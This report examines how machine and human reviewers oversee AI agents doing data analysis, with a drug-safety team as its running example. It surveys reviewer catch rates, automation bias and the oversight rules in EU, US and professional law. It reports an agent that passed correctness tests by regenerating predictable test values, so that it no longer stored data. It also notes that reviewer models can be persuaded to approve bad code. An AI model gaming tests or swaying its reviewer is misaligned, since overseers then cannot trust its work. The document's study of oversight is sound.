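The model stopped 46 of the 47 defects that the automatic checks let through. These included all 15 wrong results that the tests had missed, the kind of silent defect that people fixed only 39% of the time in Dissanayake and colleagues' study. But 11 of those 15 came from objections that auto_research's reviewing model had made during earlier work, and testing a reviewer partly on errors it has already caught makes it look better than it is. The sample is also small, and by the audit arithmetic, one miss in 47 is compatible with a true miss rate of almost 10%.

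The model also rejected 40 of the 69 changes with no planted defect, usually citing incomplete tests. Most of these objections pointed to real weaknesses, so "false alarm" is not quite accurate, but the work still had to go back.

Such a reviewer would overwhelm a person who had to investigate every objection. Suppose 1,000 changes pass the automatic checks and 20 of them are defective. At the rates in Zhou's test, the model would reject nearly all 20, plus about 570 of the 980 good ones. Only about 3% of its rejections would involve a real defect, and the person handling them would soon have good reason to stop paying attention. In auto_research, the objections go back to the agent that wrote the tool, so handling them mostly takes money and time. Three of ten trials with one coding model ended with no accepted tool because the agent ran out of attempts to pass review.

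Zhou compared eight models as reviewers. They caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects and rejected between 0 and 40 of the good changes. The three that caught the most defects also raised the most false alarms, and they sometimes gave different verdicts on identical work. The model used in the main test missed only one defect, which it rejected in two later runs.

### Shared blind spots

Two models trained by the same company may make the same mistakes, which is why auto_research uses a reviewer model from another company. JFC's panel runs on the same model as the agent it reviews. Zhou treats this risk as a conjecture, and the paper's evidence on it is thin. In five trials where the tool-writer and the reviewer came from the same company, the reviewer still rejected an average of 2.8 submissions per trial, as many as in any other group.

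Using a different company's model doesn't help if both models have the same faulty instructions. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that was told to speed up a database. The agent's version ran six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the data. The test values were predictable, so the program regenerated them when they were requested. The requirements didn't include storing what users put in the database. Krentsel and colleagues argue that adding more reviewing agents can't remove this risk if they all work from the same incomplete requirements.

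The team's plan could easily have this flaw. If the rule is to match duplicates by case number, every machine reviewer can correctly confirm that the agent did so. The 20 extra liver reports will still remain, so a person needs to question the rule itself.

### Who checks the machine reviewer?

A machine reviewer can fail without anybody noticing. Hossain and colleagues tested the software that would supply the information on their approval screen, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it missed one, the human reviewer could see a reassuring screen and have no reason to investigate.

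A second model added to check the reviewing model would itself need checking. It is better to test the reviewing model on both planted defects and correct work, as Zhou did, and to repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change. A person can also audit a random sample of the work it accepted, since reading only its rejections would reveal false alarms but never a missed defect.

The agent must not be able to influence its reviewer, so auto_research keeps the agents out of its checking code. It also gives the reviewing model no memory of earlier reviews, because telling a model that someone has already approved the work can persuade it to accept bad code.

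Krentsel and colleagues add that real-world outcomes are the final test. The drug-safety team, for example, might compare its past reports with later hospital studies or regulators' findings. This evidence arrives too late to stop a bad report, but it could expose a faulty rule that every reviewer had accepted.

### What should people keep doing?

There are strong reasons to give routine checks to machines. Scripts don't get tired, and Anthropic's classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than its 1,053 human testers did. People who no longer have to look for impossible dates or approve commands have more time to decide what the analysis should measure.

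*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers did little live monitoring of their agents and did much of their oversight before the agent started. But writing a good plan for an agent is hard. Passi and Singh point out that a brief plan leaves the method to the agent, while one that covers every detail defeats the purpose of delegating.

The opposing argument is that people who do fewer checks get less practice. Bainbridge made this point about industrial plants in 1983, and it is stronger when a machine does the checking as well as the work. The reviewer then sees only the hardest cases and misses the easy ones that would have taught them what normal work looks like.

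Another of Skitka's experiments supports both arguments. Eighty students had to respond to 100 events, half of the students with an automated aid and half without. The aid failed to announce six of the events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 against 84.

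A machine reviewer could have the same effect. Suppose a quarter of errors come from faulty instructions, and the machine catches none of those but 90% of the rest, while a person working alone catches 40% of every kind. If the person stops looking whenever the machine reports no errors, the two together catch about 68% of errors, which is still much better than the person alone. If the person decides before seeing the machine's verdict, and their misses are independent of the machine's, they catch about 81% together. So a team should use the machine reviewer but hide its verdict until the person has decided.

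For the Monday analysis, the work could be divided like this:

| Task | Who does it | When | People's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check row counts, dates, totals and the source of each number | Scripts | Every run | None |
| Check the code, and whether the report's claims match its tables | A model from a different company than the agent's | Every run | Only for disputes the agent can't resolve |
| Approve the written plan, including the duplicate rule | A pharmacologist and a statistician | When the plan changes | Varies |
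| Review cases, including two planted groups of duplicates | Case reviewer | Weekly | 15 minutes |
| Choose comparison drugs, then compare them with the agent's list | Pharmacologist | Weekly | 20 minutes |
| Decide whether to release the report | Someone who made neither earlier decision | Weekly | 15 minutes |
| Audit 25 random classifications | Someone other than the case reviewer | Weekly | 25 minutes |
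| Do steps 3 to 5 by hand | Team members in turn | Quarterly | Up to half a day |

This comes to about an hour and a half a week, twice the time of the original three checkpoints. The team can cut the time later if the planted errors and audits show that a check adds little. If the case reviewer catches fewer than half of the first 24 planted groups, the team should change what the checkpoint displays before adding a second reviewer.

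## What do laws and professional rules require?

The law requires almost none of the drug-safety team's plan, which takes about an hour and a half of people's time a week. Most rules on human review apply to other work, such as hiring staff, making medicines or lending money. They usually require a qualified person who can step in and a record of what happened, but rarely proof that this person catches errors.

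### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its human oversight rules only to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product with its own safety rules, such as a medical device.

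The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The people who noticed Robodebt's errors lacked that authority.

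Article 14 also names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether awareness is enough. They argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address two causes of the bias, the system's design and the setting in which people use it. Skitka's flight simulation supports their doubt, since training about automation bias reduced only one of the two kinds of error.

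The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that high-risk systems be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 19, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, sets the same minimum for providers. Both must keep logs longer if the system's purpose requires it. Six months can be far too short. Michigan's first computer-only fraud findings were almost four years old when the state finished its review, and an agency that kept logs for only six months would have had none left for those findings.

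Article 12 requires logs to identify the reviewer only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. For every other high-risk system, the required logs may not show who approved a result. In remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this check for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

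The provider's technical documentation must show that the system meets these requirements, including effective oversight. But none of the four articles sets a minimum catch rate or requires a deployer to measure the actual rate. A provider might try to comply with a stop button, a manual and a warning about automation bias. Technical standards could be stricter, and Laux and Ruschemeier want them to reflect research on how people work with AI.

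Those standards are late, which is one reason the EU has postponed the rules. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), all four articles will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Their wording hasn't changed, judging by the amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). However, the Commission may limit Articles 12, 14 and 19 for regulated products where other EU law protects people equally well.

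Systems already on the market or in use by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An exempt system could drift a long way without a change of design, and so remain exempt.

The Monday analysis would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, because watching for side effects isn't one of the listed uses and the pipeline isn't part of a medical device. If the team works in the EU, its employer must already support the staff's "AI literacy". The July 2026 amendment weakened this duty by adding that employers needn't guarantee any specific level of literacy.

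The Act would cover an EU welfare agency that used AI to decide whose benefits to reclaim. It might not cover an exact copy of Robodebt, because the Act isn't meant to apply to software that only follows rules written by people.

### Medicines

US rules on electronic records in the medicines industry are older and more specific about recording who did what. Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations applies to electronic records that the FDA requires, including those from drug factories and clinical trials. The software must record in a secure, time-stamped audit trail each time an operator creates, changes or deletes a record. Changes may not hide the earlier version, and the company must keep the trail for as long as the record. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as review or approval.

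Part 11 requires the reviewer's name, which Article 12 does not require for most systems. Part 11 also requires companies to validate their software, but it has no equivalent test for reviewers, so someone who signs without reading still produces a valid record.

In April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, which had used AI to create drug specifications, procedures and production records without adequate quality control (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*). According to *Won't Get Fooled Again*, the law firm AGG's account of the letter, authorised people must review and clear such documents before anyone uses them in manufacturing. The letter was apparently the agency's first enforcement action to specifically address reliance on AI.

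The EU's guide to good manufacturing practice has a similar section on computer systems, Annex 11. Depending on the risk, companies should consider keeping an audit trail of important changes and deletions. They should also document the reasons for these and review the trail regularly. A revision is under way, but the 2011 version still applied in July 2026, according to the software vendor Scilife.

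A proposed annex on AI, *Annex 22*, would go further. PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectors, helped to write it. The draft would bar large language models from any manufacturing use that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In other uses, qualified staff would be responsible for making sure that the output was suitable.

For the AI models it allows, the draft would require companies to monitor incoming data for drift and justify any decision not to retest a model after a change. A model would also have to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Brian Drapeau, who has long experience of testing sterile manufacturing, points out that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process (Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*).

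The draft also has a clause on reviewers that is more direct than anything in the four AI Act articles. If a company tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, that person's performance should be "monitored like any other manual process".

Annex 22 isn't in force, and its ban on language models may not survive. In mid-2026 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop on how manufacturers might use them safely. One of the questions listed in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* is whether human oversight would be enough to ensure accuracy. Inspectors planned to give the Commission a final text by the end of 2026, according to *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*. In October, IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) still described the annex as a draft.

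Neither annex covers the Monday analysis, which concerns a medicine already on sale and not how a factory makes it. Part 11 might cover some of it. The FDA requires manufacturers to keep records of reported side effects, so those records fall under Part 11 if the team works for the manufacturer. It is less clear whether Part 11 also covers every file the agent creates. Guidance on AI in this field is still developing. Meeting notes from EMA (2026) mention joint work with the FDA and a report by CIOMS, an international medical-research organisation.

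### Banks

Until 17 April 2026, the main US guidance on the risks of statistical models in banking was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve replaced it that day with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. Two other bank regulators issued the same text, which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance recommends "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have enough influence to get the model changed. It also says banks should compare a model's output with what actually happened. Where internal audit has a role, it generally evaluates whether these checks are rigorous and effective.

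But the guidance isn't enforceable, and it excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving. Banks have to choose their own controls for these systems. The OCC, which regulates national banks, promised in *Model Risk Management* (2026) to issue a request for information about them "in the near future". The request was still being planned in July, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

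This guidance doesn't apply to the drug-safety team, which isn't a bank. If a bank ran the same eight steps on customer complaints, the guidance wouldn't cover the agent. It also wouldn't cover a ratio that only divides one share by another, because it excludes simple arithmetic. It would cover a complex statistical model fitted at step 6, and validating that model would include examining how the agent had selected the data, even though the guidance doesn't cover the agent itself.

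### Reviews of medical studies

Researchers who combine the results of published studies follow professional standards on AI. In 2025 Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence published a joint position statement on its use. The statement supports a set of guidelines called RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence synthesis). Under these standards, authors remain responsible for their review. They should use AI with human oversight and report any use in which it makes or suggests judgements. They should also be able to show that AI won't compromise the rigour of the review.

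Demonstrating this is harder than adding human oversight. Lin and Yeh say that meta-pipe's five human decision points align with the statement and with RAISE, but they had not yet validated the pipeline. They also acknowledge that its default search omits Embase and CENTRAL, two databases that Cochrane reviews are normally expected to search. A person could make all five decisions carefully and still publish a review that misses important studies.

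The statement doesn't apply to the Monday analysis, because the team counts reports in a database and doesn't combine published studies.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | Who must be able to step in | What people must record | Must anyone show that review works? | Does it cover the Monday analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Trained overseers with authority | Automatic logs, for at least six months | Providers must show that effective oversight is possible, with no set catch rate | Probably not |
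| US Part 11 | Authorised staff | Every change, and the name, time and meaning of each signature | No | Perhaps some records |
| EU Annex 11 | Qualified staff with defined responsibilities | Important changes and deletions, with reasons, depending on risk | No | No |
| EU Annex 22 (draft) | A trained operator, where a person makes the decision | Tests, changes and human reviews | Yes, if the company tested the model less | No |
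| US bank guidance (not enforceable) | Independent experts with influence | An inventory of models, and adequate documentation | Internal audit may assess it | No |
| Cochrane statement and RAISE | The review's authors | Any AI use that makes or suggests judgements | Authors must show that AI doesn't compromise rigour | No |

### Can a rule requiring oversight do harm?

Ben Green, a technology-policy researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people can't do the job these policies give them, for much the same reasons that reviewers stop catching errors. As a result, he said, the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt an unreliable algorithm, assign a person to check it and tell the public that a safeguard is in place. If the system then harms somebody,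 the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer. Johannes Walter, an economic researcher, similarly complained in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

This could happen under draft Annex 22, which allows a company to test a model less if a person makes the final decision. Suppose thorough testing would have cut a model's error rate from 15% to 5%, but the company skips it and relies on a reviewer who catches 39% of errors, the rate for silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' Python study. About 9% of decisions will be wrong, compared with 5% for the tested model with no reviewer. The reviewer would have to catch two-thirds of the errors to match the tested model. The clause on monitoring the operator would partly address this problem, since it would give the company a chance to discover that the catch rate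 was too low.

Green's second claim is harder to establish than his first because it depends on what officials would have done without a duty to provide oversight. They might have rejected a flawed algorithm, or they might have used it with nobody checking it.

Michigan later reversed a smaller share of the fraud findings that involved an investigator than of those that didn't. This suggests that weak review can be better than none, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. It is only a weak objection to Green, who doesn't propose removing people but objects to treating their presence as proof that a system is safe to use.

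Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. Someone who loses a benefit can ask a named official to explain the decision and reverse it. This is a good reason to involve a person in decisions about individuals, if the official has the time and power to act. It is less relevant to the Monday analysis, since a patient harmed by a missed warning would probably never learn that the report existed.

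Green instead proposes what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that people can carry out the oversight it plans. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead. Public approval makes less sense for a company's internal analysis, but a company could easily adopt the requirement for evidence.

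Drapeau proposes something similar for drug manufacturers. A company would qualify a particular person to review a particular version of a system on a particular task, against criteria set in advance. If any of these changed, it would have to reassess the qualification. The reviewer would qualify by showing, for example, that they can detect an invented reference, or an altered fact when time is short, not by taking a course on AI risks.

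For such a test, the team could give its pharmacologist 20 bad comparison lists mixed with 20 good ones. At 20 minutes per list, this would take about 13 hours, more than three-quarters of the time the pharmacologist spends on the weekly lists in a year. If the pharmacologist caught 16 of the 20 bad lists, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would run from about 56% to 94%. Repeating the whole test for every new version of the model would be hard to justify, so the team might use a shorter one for small updates.

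Passing the test would show that the pharmacologist can recognise a bad list when half of the lists are bad. In the weekly work, perhaps one list in fifty is bad, and the pharmacologist may miss a larger share of them, as the radiologists did when cancer was rare. A test before the pipeline starts can identify a reviewer who lacks the knowledge for the job. The team would have to keep planting errors in the real work to learn whether a knowledgeable reviewer is still paying attention a year later.
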